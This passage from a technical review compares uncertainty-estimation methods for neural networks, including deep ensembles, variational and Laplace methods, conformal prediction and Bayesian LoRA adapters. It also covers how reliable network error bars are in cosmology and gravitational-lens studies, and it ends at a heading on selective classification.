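Each term measures how well the combination would predict an example that the fits had not seen, using an approximation that avoids retraining for every example. A third rule, pseudo-Bayesian model averaging, weights each fit by the exponential of its total log score on left-out examples. Under this rule, a lead of 5 nats in total score gives one of two fits 99.3% of the weight, so the average is close to a single fit. It did worse than stacking and equal weights, which both improved predictions and intervals. Stacking had slightly better coverage. Sheinkman and Wade report that the combinations were about as accurate as HMC, and ten fits take less than a third as long as one HMC run. These results come from fitting a curve with one input, which is a poor guide to image classifiers.

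### Ensembles and variational networks on scientific data

Chemists train networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms because the exact calculation is slow. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares an ensemble of five such networks with mean-field inference and a radial version of it, using 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. The radial version separately draws the direction and length of the random change to the weights. All the networks had two hidden layers of 15 units.

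Energy errors below are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Calibration error is the gap between the intervals' stated and actual coverage. The last column gives the rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the actual error.

| Training data | Method | Mean energy error | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Deep ensemble | 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All | Mean-field | 21 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
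| All | Radial | 21 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| One fifth | Deep ensemble | 35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| One fifth | Mean-field | 54 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| One fifth | Radial | 77 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The radial network had the best calibration but the least useful uncertainty estimates. With one fifth of the data, its negative log-likelihood was 58, compared with −3.3 for the ensemble, because it made some very large errors on predictions to which it assigned very low uncertainty. The calibration error counts how many values fall outside an interval, not how far outside they are, so a few very large errors hardly affect it.

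Training on all the data took 1.3 hours for the whole ensemble and 1.2 hours for the mean-field network. Predicting the test set took the ensemble 0.03 seconds and the mean-field network 0.64 seconds, because the latter needed 20 draws of the weights. An ensemble can therefore take less computing time overall, even though it needs five training runs.

On a more varied set of 7,165 small molecules, the variational networks had slightly lower root-mean-square errors than the ensemble (13.3 and 13.0, compared with 15.2). The ensemble had the lowest mean error, which gives large errors less weight. Its uncertainty estimates also tracked its errors much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.15 and 0.11 for the variational networks.

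Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, found more support for variational networks. Their classifiers predicted which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, and identified cell types from gene activity. They trained a mean-field network, an MC dropout network and an ensemble of ten networks to similar accuracy. Then they introduced one known fault into the training data and checked whether uncertainty rose for the affected class.

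In one test, cutting the training examples of erythroblasts, a type of blood cell, from 2,673 to 587 raised the typical spread of predictions for that type about 49-fold with the mean-field network and 2.3-fold with the ensemble, but did not change it with dropout. On a protein-binding task with unequal classes, the ensemble's confidence rose for every class, including the one that was now relatively rare. With every method, swapping half the labels of two proteins increased the spread most for those two.

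The method whose uncertainty rises most on unfamiliar data is not always the best at detecting that data. Among networks trained on human RNA and then applied to coronavirus genomes, the mean-field network's uncertainty increased the most on the probability scale. However, dropout had the highest AUROC for telling viral from human sequences, at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the mean-field network and 0.84 for the ensemble.

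### Why the rankings disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different scores, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Saran and colleagues measured the response to faults in the training data, while Farris and colleagues measured how well uncertainty tracked the size of the error.

Deep ensembles leave out more of the uncertainty when training data are scarce, and small data sets also make comparisons between methods less reliable. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) attributes some inconsistent rankings to chance differences in the data, which affect both the fitted network and the estimate of its score. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports that a score from a single training run can be far from the average over many runs, especially at particular training-set sizes. Scores for MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop were mostly stable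 in its tests, but Saran and colleagues cite work that places deep ensembles among the methods most affected.

A method with stable scores can still be hard to train. In the genomics study, the mean-field network was sensitive to the optimiser and the learning rate. On one balanced task, its accuracy was between 92% and 95% in four runs and 65% in the fifth. The ensemble's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points. A research group that tunes its variational network carefully may therefore rank it much higher than a group that uses default settings.

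### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. It needs labelled calibration cases that the classifier has not trained on. For 90% coverage with 99 such cases, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Compute a score for each calibration case, equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
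2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. (With n cases and a permitted error rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
3. For a new case, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.8. If the car's classifier gives "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

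The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and the set then contains the correct label. This holds for any network, prior or posterior. A poor classifier gets the same coverage, but its sets are larger and less useful.

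However, the 90% is an average over all cases. If coverage is 95% by day and 70% at night, and one case in five occurs at night, the average is exactly 90%. If the car later does half its driving at night, coverage falls to 82.5% even though the classifier has not changed. Fog or a new type of vehicle could lower it further, because the new scores would no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. If an object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, no set can contain its correct label.

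Recalibrating on cases from the new conditions restores the guarantee, but it requires labels for those cases. Saran and colleagues point out that reliable labels are often missing in genomics, which makes both conformal prediction and ordinary calibration hard to use.

### When is better calibration worth a loss of accuracy?

Giving up accuracy to improve calibration on familiar inputs is hard to justify, because temperature scaling can improve calibration without changing a classifier's decisions. Suppose one two-class classifier is right 95% of the time but always reports 99% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its negative log-likelihood is worse, at 0.325 compared with 0.240 for the first. Temperature scaling can lower the first classifier's confidence to 95%, which improves its score to 0.199 and leaves its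 accuracy unchanged.

Accepting lower accuracy on ordinary data in return for better probabilities on shifted data can make sense when an engineer expects a shift and has no labels from the new conditions. On MNIST, the mean-field network was somewhat less accurate on ordinary digits but gave much better probabilities on strongly rotated ones. That advantage may not carry over to larger networks. In the HMC study of CIFAR-10, mean-field inference was less accurate than the deep ensemble on both ordinary and corrupted images.

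Training several networks is the safer choice when accuracy and the ranking of errors matter most and the system can run a few passes per prediction. It improved accuracy in most of these comparisons and also helped variational networks. For intervals around a probability learned from a small data set, the evidence favours a well-mixed Markov chain, or an ensemble trained on resampled data if the chain would take too long. Last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling suit systems that can run only one pass.

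## Do the methods still work on large pretrained networks?

Few developers could afford to train a deep ensemble of language models with billions of weights. They usually start from one pretrained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller data set for their task. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) argues that Bayesian methods have more to offer in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning on scarce data tends to make them overconfident. Fine-tuning also takes little computation, which leaves room for the extra computation that Bayesian methods need.

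A language model can act as a classifier if the prompt lists the possible answers as A, B, C and D. Applying softmax to the model's scores for those four letters gives class probabilities, so the measures used for image classifiers still apply.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the layers. For a layer with weight table W₀, the new table is

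W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536. Yang and colleagues adapted Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, by training about six million. A Bayesian version puts a posterior over these added weights only.

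### A Laplace fit after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter and predicts with the linearised network. It uses the Kronecker-factored (KFAC) curvature, treating A and B as separate layers. For the layer above, A and B each have one 8 by 8 KFAC table and one 4,096 by 4,096 table, which is as large as W₀. Storing the larger tables would cancel the memory saved by LoRA, so the method keeps low-rank approximations of them.

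Laplace-LoRA was tested on six question-answering tasks. In the small version of Winogrande, the model trains on 640 examples and then chooses which of two words fills a blank. Laplace-LoRA left the accuracy at about 67% and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.312 to 0.021. An ensemble of three adapters reduced it only to 0.247. Although the ordinary adapter answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, its negative log-likelihood was 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 it would score by always giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Laplace-LoRA scored 0.60.

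The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar subjects. When a model fine-tuned on elementary science questions was tested on law, Laplace-LoRA lowered its ECE from 0.352 to 0.247. The model's accuracy was about 37%.

Temperature scaling was competitive with Laplace-LoRA when Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data to tune both methods. Its ECE was worse on small Winogrande (0.128 compared with 0.078) but better on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions (0.046 compared with 0.075). Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower negative log-likelihood on all six tasks. It can also set its prior without held-out data, which matters when there are only a few hundred examples.

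The fit added 1–5% to the memory used in fine-tuning and 2–14% to the time. Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times during each run, and they estimate that computing it once would add about 1%.

### Variational and training-free adapters

BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to A and leaves B as ordinary weights. In the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this adds 32,768 standard deviations. ScalaBL needs only eight, because it places a list s of eight random numbers between the two tables:

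W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) starts from a trained adapter and adds Gaussian noise to A, with less noise in the directions that B amplifies most. A single number sets the noise level for the whole model, and a binary search finds the largest value that keeps the negative log-likelihood on a reference data set almost unchanged.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the adapter as a form of sparse Gaussian process, with ordinary LoRA as the limit in which the uncertainty disappears. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, the paper reports that the method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes 1.2 times as much compute to train as LoRA. The largest reported reduction in ECE is 84%.

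### How the adapters compare

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these methods on the Qwen3 family of models. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the versions with eight billion weights, averaged over four runs. SLAKE consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images and has 1,681 training examples. The ensemble has ten adapters.

| Method | Winogrande, 640 examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples | SLAKE |
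|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 76.0%, 0.227 | 85.9%, 0.053 | 89.2%, 0.100 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.0%, 0.126 | 85.9%, 0.058 | 89.2%, 0.032 |
| MC dropout | 75.9%, 0.225 | 85.7%, 0.053 | 88.7%, 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble | 76.0%, 0.198 | 85.2%, 0.052 | 89.3%, 0.082 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.0%, 0.189 | 85.9%, 0.023 | 89.1%, 0.109 |
| BLoB | 77.1%, 0.108 | 85.0%, 0.035 | 88.6%, 0.049 |
| ScalaBL | 76.1%, 0.125 | 82.5%, 0.023 | 87.7%, 0.037 |
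| TFB | 76.1%, 0.199 | 85.7%, 0.041 | 88.5%, 0.081 |

BLoB roughly halved the ECE with 640 training examples. With 10,234 examples, ordinary fine-tuning already produced fairly good calibration, which left much less room for improvement. The ensemble helped little on the small data set, plausibly because all ten adapters modify the same pretrained network and so share its mistakes.

Temperature scaling nearly matched BLoB on the small Winogrande data set and beat every Bayesian method on SLAKE. The Winogrande comparison favours temperature scaling because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled validation examples, 47 times as many as the adapters had for training. A developer with that many labels would use most of them for fine-tuning. Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer, and 355 were enough on SLAKE. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a developer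 who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier would probably do better to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

A low ECE can be misleading in smaller models. On Winogrande with 640 examples, the version with 0.6 billion weights reached 57.4% accuracy with ordinary LoRA and 50.1% with BLoB, about what guessing would give. BLoB's ECE was still only 0.016, because the model gave both answers a probability of about one half.

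Laplace-LoRA did far worse here than in the original study. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge rose steadily with model size, from 0.057 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.457 at 14 billion. The 8-billion-weight model was 87.9% accurate with an ECE of 0.429. It must have been severely underconfident, because overconfidence can add at most 0.12 to the ECE of a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time. A prior variance that suits Llama2 but not Qwen3 could have this effect, though the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

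Prediction is where the added cost is highest. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and MC dropout each ran the whole language model ten times per question. This took no more memory than an ordinary adapter, because the passes ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA doesn't need ten passes, but its memory use during prediction grew steeply with model size. (The 1–5% in the original study refers to fine-tuning.)

The benchmark's evidence for Bayesian adapters is stronger when labels are very scarce. In one test, each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chose ten more to label. The Bayesian methods chose by mutual information, and the others by the entropy of the prediction. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower negative log-likelihood than the non-Bayesian ones. ScalaBL, whose development Samplawski also led, did especially well. It is unclear how much of the advantage came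 from choosing better examples, because Bayesian adapters also tend to give better probabilities than non-Bayesian ones trained on the same small data set.

### Training every weight with IVON

The variational optimiser IVON is meant for training whole networks. Shen and colleagues presented it in *Variational Learning Is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), where they claim that it matches ordinary training on large networks. It learns an independent Gaussian for each weight, but doesn't train the standard deviation as a separate parameter. It computes it from a running estimate h of the curvature of the loss:

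σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

where δ is the strength of the weight decay and λ is normally the number of training examples. Standard optimisers already keep a running average of squared slopes for each weight, so storing h takes about the same memory.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues have since used IVON on image classifiers in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025), with settings for about 1.28 million training images. They started h at 0.05 with a weight decay of 0.00005, which gives an initial standard deviation of about 0.004. If h stays the same, four times as much data halves the standard deviation. Their experiments measured how uncertainty changes, so they don't test the claim that IVON matches ordinary training. Samplawski and colleagues did not include IVON in their benchmark, so it doesn't show how IVON compares with BLoB on the same tasks.

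### Does enough data make epistemic uncertainty negligible?

Gillis and Trappenberg state the standard view that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Sceptics infer that networks trained on huge data sets have no need of Bayesian methods. Rosso and colleagues tested this by training networks on increasing shares of a data set and measuring the average mutual information on test images. They used MC dropout, deep ensembles, Markov chain sampling of the first one or two layers, and other methods. In most cases, the uncertainty roughly followed a power law,

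epistemic uncertainty ∝ 1 / N^γ

where N is the number of training examples. In simple statistical models with identifiable parameters, γ is 1. In the networks it varied unpredictably with the architecture and training settings. The difference is large in practice. Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.05 nats. Reducing it to 0.005 would take 500,000 images if γ is 1, but five billion if γ is 0.2.

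Model size also had a weak effect. In image transformers trained with dropout, uncertainty scaled as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent below 0.2 in absolute value, so a network ten times larger would have at most 37% less uncertainty. With one training method, which steers the weights towards flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose as the amount of data increased.

Rosso and colleagues conclude that "so much data" is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. Their evidence for large networks is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The CIFAR-10 experiments used four training-set sizes, from a quarter of the data to all of it, and many smooth curves look like a power law over a fourfold range. Much of the evidence also comes from MC dropout at a fixed rate, whose spread doesn't necessarily shrink with more data, even when the posterior's does.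 The clearest results came from a two-dimensional toy problem, where uncertainty measured with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept falling along a power law up to a million examples, and uncertainty from a Laplace approximation fell at a rate approaching the classical 1/N. These experiments show that epistemic uncertainty can fall slowly, but not how much remains in a large network's exact posterior.

In contrast, when Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 with Laplace-LoRA on increasing amounts of data, the measured uncertainty stayed flat. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data being negligible compared with the enormous pretraining data set. This may be right for ARC, one of the two tasks, because fine-tuning hardly improves modern models on it. But on Winogrande, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 71.7% after fine-tuning on 160 examples to 85.9% with 10,234. If measured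 uncertainty stayed flat on a task like that, it would not reflect what the model had learned.

### When large models stop disagreeing

Separately trained networks can agree closely even when they still have much to learn. Rosso and colleagues cite Kirsch's 2024 paper, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, on the collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models. This collapse can make the models' predictions overconfident. As the paper's title implies, a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. Averaging removes much of the variation that would otherwise make separately trained networks disagree.

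A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. In the earlier example of the entropy split, networks that predicted either 0.9 or 0.1 for a label had a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 was epistemic. Now suppose that each ensemble member is the average of 25 independent small networks of this kind. The members' predictions cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the epistemic part falls to about 0.013 nats. The total is still 0.693, so the entropy split now counts almost all of the uncertainty as noise in the data, even though the small networks disagree as much as before.

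This could also explain the slow fall in mutual information with model size that Rosso and colleagues measured. Mutual information alone can't show whether larger networks have learned more or only agree more, which is a problem for any system that relies on disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### What a posterior over adapters leaves out

Papamarkou and colleagues made the general case for Bayesian methods in a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning Is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. Its co-authors include Aitchison, who also co-wrote the Laplace-LoRA paper, and Filippone, who also co-wrote the scaling study. Rosso and colleagues cite the position paper on the need for sound uncertainty in decisions such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. The adapter results support part of its argument, since fine-tuned models are often badly overconfident and a posterior over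 a small fraction of the weights can correct much of that overconfidence.

An adapter's posterior treats the pretrained weights as certain, so if the pretrained model is wrong about a disease, every sampled adapter starts from the same error. This limitation is clearest in ScalaBL, whose samples differ only through the term B diag(s) A x, where x is the input to the layer. With a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs, Ax is zero throughout a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. For any input in that subspace, the layer gives the same output in every sample, however poor the pretrained weights are there. Real inputs rarely lie entirely in such a subspace, but much of the difference between an unusual input and a familiar one could.

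According to Rosso and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network with only some of its weights random can still represent any predictive distribution under fairly simple conditions. This answers the claim that a partial posterior is too limited in principle. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples will find the right distribution, and those examples may contain no evidence about the false belief.

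MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, is a useful test because fine-tuning hardly improved the model's accuracy of about 50%. Ordinary LoRA on the eight-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.439 and an accuracy of 51%. BLoB reduced the ECE to 0.171 and ScalaBL to 0.153, and they raised accuracy to 57% and 58%. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.097 and Laplace-LoRA 0.069. The Bayesian adapters therefore removed much of the overconfidence even where the pretrained model knew little. But ECE averages over all the questions, so lowering confidence on every answer can reduce it without identifying which answers are wrong. A direct test of the objection would need questions on subjects known to be missing from the pretraining data.

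## How reliable are the error bars when the network estimates a physical quantity?

Networks that estimate physical quantities usually learn from simulations. A cosmologist chooses a density of dark matter, simulates a patch of sky in a universe with that density, and trains the network to recover the density from the image. As with the galaxy clusters in the first section, the true values are known, so the error bars are easy to check.

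### Two spreads in one error bar

For each image, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where y is the true value. Perreault Levasseur, Hezaveh and Wechsler (2017), in *Uncertainties in Parameters Estimated with Neural Networks*, point out that this loss needs no labels for the variance. The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is too large. For an error of 0.2, the loss is lowest at σ² = 0.04.

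A Bayesian network repeats the prediction with T draws of the weights. The total variance V combines their outputs in the same way as for a deep ensemble:

V = (1/T) Σₜ σₜ² + (1/T) Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two draws give means of 1.0 and 1.4 with variances of 0.04 and 0.06. The total variance is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the estimate is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

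The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is only approximate. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues note that a network with large errors learns a larger σ to account for them, so some of the network's own error ends up in the supposedly aleatoric term.

Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside a stated interval. If the predicted distribution is Gaussian and correct, one standard deviation either side of the mean should cover 68.3% of cases, two 95.5%, and three 99.7%. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone moves the measured one-standard-deviation coverage by about 1.5 percentage points.

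### Maps of the early universe

In *Parameters Estimation for the Cosmic Microwave Background with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hortúa, Volpi and colleagues (2020) compared four ways of sampling the weights. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe. They simulated 50,000 maps of it, each 20 degrees across, and trained networks to estimate the densities of ordinary matter and cold dark matter and the strength of the initial fluctuations. They used modified versions of two image networks, VGG and AlexNet, with about 60,000 weights each, and ran every test map through the network 2,500 times.

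| Method | Squared error, VGG | Squared error, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Flipout | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian weights, one perturbation per batch | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| DropConnect | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Flipout and the method in the third row use the same family of distributions over the weights, so the gap between them shows how much noisy gradients can harm training. It is not evidence that Flipout's family is closer to the posterior. Hortúa and colleagues suspect that DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units, added so much noise to the convolutional layers that training became unstable.

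The aleatoric part of the variance was 0.090 with dropout and 0.015 with Flipout. Both networks learned from the same kind of map, so noise in the maps can't explain a sixfold difference. Much of the dropout network's "aleatoric" variance must come from its failure to extract information from the maps.

The epistemic part was much smaller, at 0.0024 for dropout and 0.0011 for Flipout. Training on 60% of the data raised it to 0.0033 and 0.0013, as it should. In both networks trained on the full data, it made up less than 7% of the total variance, so leaving it out would have narrowed the error bars by less than 4%. Good coverage in such a network is therefore weak evidence that the distribution over its weights is right.

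### Tuning the coverage

Hortúa and colleagues measured coverage for all three quantities at once, using an ellipsoid in place of an interval. They tuned Flipout with a penalty on ρ, the stored number that sets each weight's standard deviation. Since ρ starts near −9, a penalty that pulls it towards zero widens the distribution over the weights. AlexNet gave these results:

| Strength of the penalty | Coverage of 68.3% region | Coverage of 95.5% region | Coverage of 99.7% region |
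|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.000006 | 68.2% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.0001 | 89.6% | 99.4% | 100% |

The untuned network was close to calibrated. If the errors in three quantities were Gaussian, standard deviations about 5% too small would lower the coverage from 68.3% to 63.3%.

The dropout rate plays the same role as the penalty. When the rate was too low, AlexNet's 68.3% regions contained the true value in only 52.1% of cases. A rate of about 7% gave the right coverage, but the network performed best at 10%, so tuning the rate for coverage can mean losing some accuracy.

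Neither kind of tuning worked on VGG, whose regions were too wide. Its layers use batch renormalisation, a variant of batch normalisation, which standardises the outputs and so cancels much of the effect of the tuning. Hortúa and colleagues instead multiplied the trained network's covariance by a single number, chosen to bring the coverage close to the stated levels. This leaves the estimates unchanged, and they recommend it over tuning during training.

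As with temperature scaling, a single number can't correct every confidence level at once. After this correction, a VGG network that also received maps of the radiation's polarisation had coverage of 68.6%, 94.7% and 98.8%. The largest region should miss 0.3% of cases but missed 1.2%, four times as many. Scientists rely on those rare cases when they want to rule out a theory.

Improving the likelihood doesn't ensure good coverage either. Hortúa and colleagues tried several corrections that adjust the last layer or rescale the covariance to minimise the negative log-likelihood. It fell from −5.93 to between −6.06 and −6.71, but the coverage of the 68.3% region rose to between 77% and 80%, above the intended 68.3%.

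### Narrower intervals from MCMC

An interval with perfect coverage can still be uninformative, just as a calibrated classifier can. The dark matter densities in the simulations were spread evenly from 0.06 to 0.22, so giving the interval 0.14 ± 0.076 for every map would cover 95% of them. The network's intervals were much narrower than that, and MCMC's were narrower still. For one map with a true density of 0.1736, the network's 95% interval was 0.178 ± 0.016 and MCMC's was 0.1734 ± 0.0031, about five times narrower.

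This was a favourable case for MCMC, which worked from the power spectrum, a measure of how strong the fluctuations are at each angular scale. If the fluctuations are Gaussian, the power spectra contain all the statistical information in the sky, and the likelihood has an explicit formula. Networks are more useful where no such formula exists.

Speed is the network's main advantage. Hortúa and colleagues say that MCMC was 10,000 times slower, but their runtimes of about four hours for MCMC and ten seconds for the network give a factor nearer 1,500. Neither figure includes the time to simulate the maps and train the network. MCMC also ran on an ordinary laptop processor.

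The two methods also work well together. When Hortúa and colleagues used the network's covariance to propose the Markov chain's moves, the run time fell from 4.0 hours to 1.6 for temperature maps and from 4.4 to 3.1 with polarisation. The final intervals were nearly the same as those from MCMC alone. An inaccurate covariance from the network would slow the chain but not change the distribution the chain samples from in the long run.

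### Gravitational lenses

A massive galaxy can bend the light of an object behind it into arcs or several separate images. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout to estimate eight properties of such lenses, including the size of the ring of light and the shape of the galaxy's mass. They tried dropout rates of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20% and tested each network on 1,000 simulated images. The uncertainty intervals were slightly too narrow at 1% and too wide at 10% and 20%. At 3%, the intervals contained the true values, on average, about as often as their stated levels implied.

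Coverage varied around the average across the eight properties. The nominal 68.3% intervals contained the true value in 74.8% of cases for the size of the ring but only 62.0% for one component of the distortion caused by neighbouring mass. Both gaps are about four times what chance would produce. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues suggest giving each property its own final layers and dropout rate, but they consider the existing coverage good enough for most practical purposes.

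More dropout does not always widen the intervals relative to the errors. Park, Wagner-Carena and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Gravitational Lens Modeling with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a 101-layer network on 512,000 simulated lenses and tried rates of 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%. The highest rate made the intervals too narrow. It also raised the typical error by 30% compared with the 0.1% rate, and the stated uncertainty did not keep up. (Park and colleagues call this network "overconfident", a word that Hortúa and colleagues use for intervals that are too wide.)

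Coverage was almost the same without dropout as with 0.1% dropout. Park and colleagues think the training set was large enough to leave little epistemic uncertainty. Dropout at a fixed rate is poor evidence for this, since its spread may not match the posterior's. But the result shows that a network with fixed weights can have well-calibrated error bars on simulations like those it trained on.

### Radio signals from early hydrogen

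Neutral hydrogen emits radio waves with a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Astronomers hope to use this signal to map the period when the first stars and galaxies ionised the gas around them. In *Parameters Estimation from the 21 cm Signal Using Variational Inference*, Hortúa, Volpi and Malagò (2020) estimated four quantities from 6,000 simulations of the signal. They conclude that dropout underestimates the uncertainty and Flipout overestimates it.

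Flipout's nominal 68.3% intervals support this, since they contained the true value between 70.2% and 75.4% of the time. The best dropout network's coverage averaged 68.1%, almost exactly the nominal level, but it was 76.1% for one quantity and 58.5% for another, the efficiency with which galaxies ionise the gas. Dropout's intervals for this efficiency therefore missed the true value too often across the test set, even though they could be very wide. In one example with a true value of 60.7, dropout's 95% interval was 53 ± 30, compared with 61 ± 10 for Flipout.

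*From ANN to BNN* (Mahida, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses the network in the opposite direction. The network takes three properties of the ionisation process as input and predicts statistics of the radio signal, replacing a slow simulation. An MCMC run then compares these predictions with the observed signal to find which properties fit. This comparison can include the network's uncertainty as well as the telescope's noise. If the noise in one measurement has a standard deviation of 3 and the network's independent error has a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation is 5. An ordinary network doesn't estimate its own error, so the comparison would omit it and the final intervals would be too narrow.

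Mahida and colleagues sampled the weights with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which was practical because the network for the power spectrum has only about 11,000 weights. As they cut the training set from 7,150 simulations to 1,000 and then 500, the network's error bars widened. In the case they plot, the true power spectrum stayed within three standard deviations of the prediction throughout. This is a weak test, because error bars that are far too wide would pass it. They also report tighter constraints on the ionisation properties than an ordinary network gave, but these are an improvement only if their coverage is right.

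### The training set as a hidden prior

The mix of simulations in the training set acts as a prior on the physical quantity. Park and colleagues call this the "implicit prior". A network trained mostly on one kind of lens learns that an ambiguous image probably shows that kind, which is correct for its training set. Their network learned almost nothing from the images about the size of the light source, and its error bars were about as wide as the spread of sizes in the training set.

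Their simulations drew the steepness of each galaxy's mass profile from a Gaussian with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose an image can measure the steepness with an error of 0.1. A perfect network then gives an estimate halfway between the measurement and 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Over the whole training distribution, its 68.3% intervals contain the true value 68.3% of the time. But they contain it 84% of the time for galaxies with a true steepness of 2.0, and 28% of the time for those with a steepness of 2.2. If real galaxies tend to be about that steep, most of the intervals will miss the true value, even though the network passed every test on simulations.

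When astronomers know the real distribution, they can correct for the difference:

corrected posterior ∝ network's posterior × (real distribution / training distribution)

This division becomes unstable where the training set has almost no examples. Park and colleagues therefore recommend broad training distributions and warn that narrow ones can bias the results. Mahida and colleagues' approach largely avoids the problem because it specifies the prior on the physical quantities explicitly in the MCMC run, and the training set affects only how accurately the network predicts the signal.

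### When the simulator is wrong

A posterior over the weights describes which networks fit the simulations. More simulations narrow the posterior, even if they all leave out the same physical effect. Charnock and colleagues say that uncertainty about realistic data and ignorance of the underlying physics can both bias a network's predictions, and that such bias is hard to distinguish from a real feature of the data.

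Some of the omissions are deliberate. A real radio survey looks further back in time at greater distances, but Mahida and colleagues simulated the universe at a single moment because including this effect for every set of inputs would have taken too much computing time and storage. Park and colleagues assumed that the extra mass along the line of sight to their lenses averages zero. They acknowledge that real lens galaxies tend to lie in groups, so the true average is probably above zero.

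Combining many observations makes a small shared error much more serious. Park and colleagues used their lenses to estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, which they set to 70 in the simulations. One lens gave it to within about 9.3%, and 200 lenses together to within 0.7%, with no detectable bias. If the extra mass in real lenses averaged 0.02 in their units instead of zero, every estimate would be about 2% too high. The 68.3% interval from a single lens would still contain the true value about 67% of the time, but the interval from all 200 only about 4% of the time.

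Wider error bars may give some warning when real images look unlike the simulated ones. In Perreault Levasseur and colleagues' tests, the error bars kept widening as they added more noise than the training images had contained. Unlike noise, which is visible in the image, extra mass spread evenly along the line of sight can't be detected from the positions and brightness of a lens's images, as Park and colleagues explain. It still changes the time delays between those images, but no distribution over the network's weights could widen the error bars in response.

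## When does acting on uncertainty make a classifier safer?

A classifier's uncertainty can prevent harm only if it changes what somebody does. Usually, the classifier withholds its answer on doubtful cases and passes them to a human or a fallback system, a step known as referral. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach, selective classification, as a prediction combined with a confidence score. The classifier answers if the score reaches a threshold τ and otherwise refuses. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. A classifier that answers only the easiest cases can have a very low selective risk and still be of little use, so the threshold should depend on how harmful errors are and how burdensome referrals are.

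### The rule for withholding an answer

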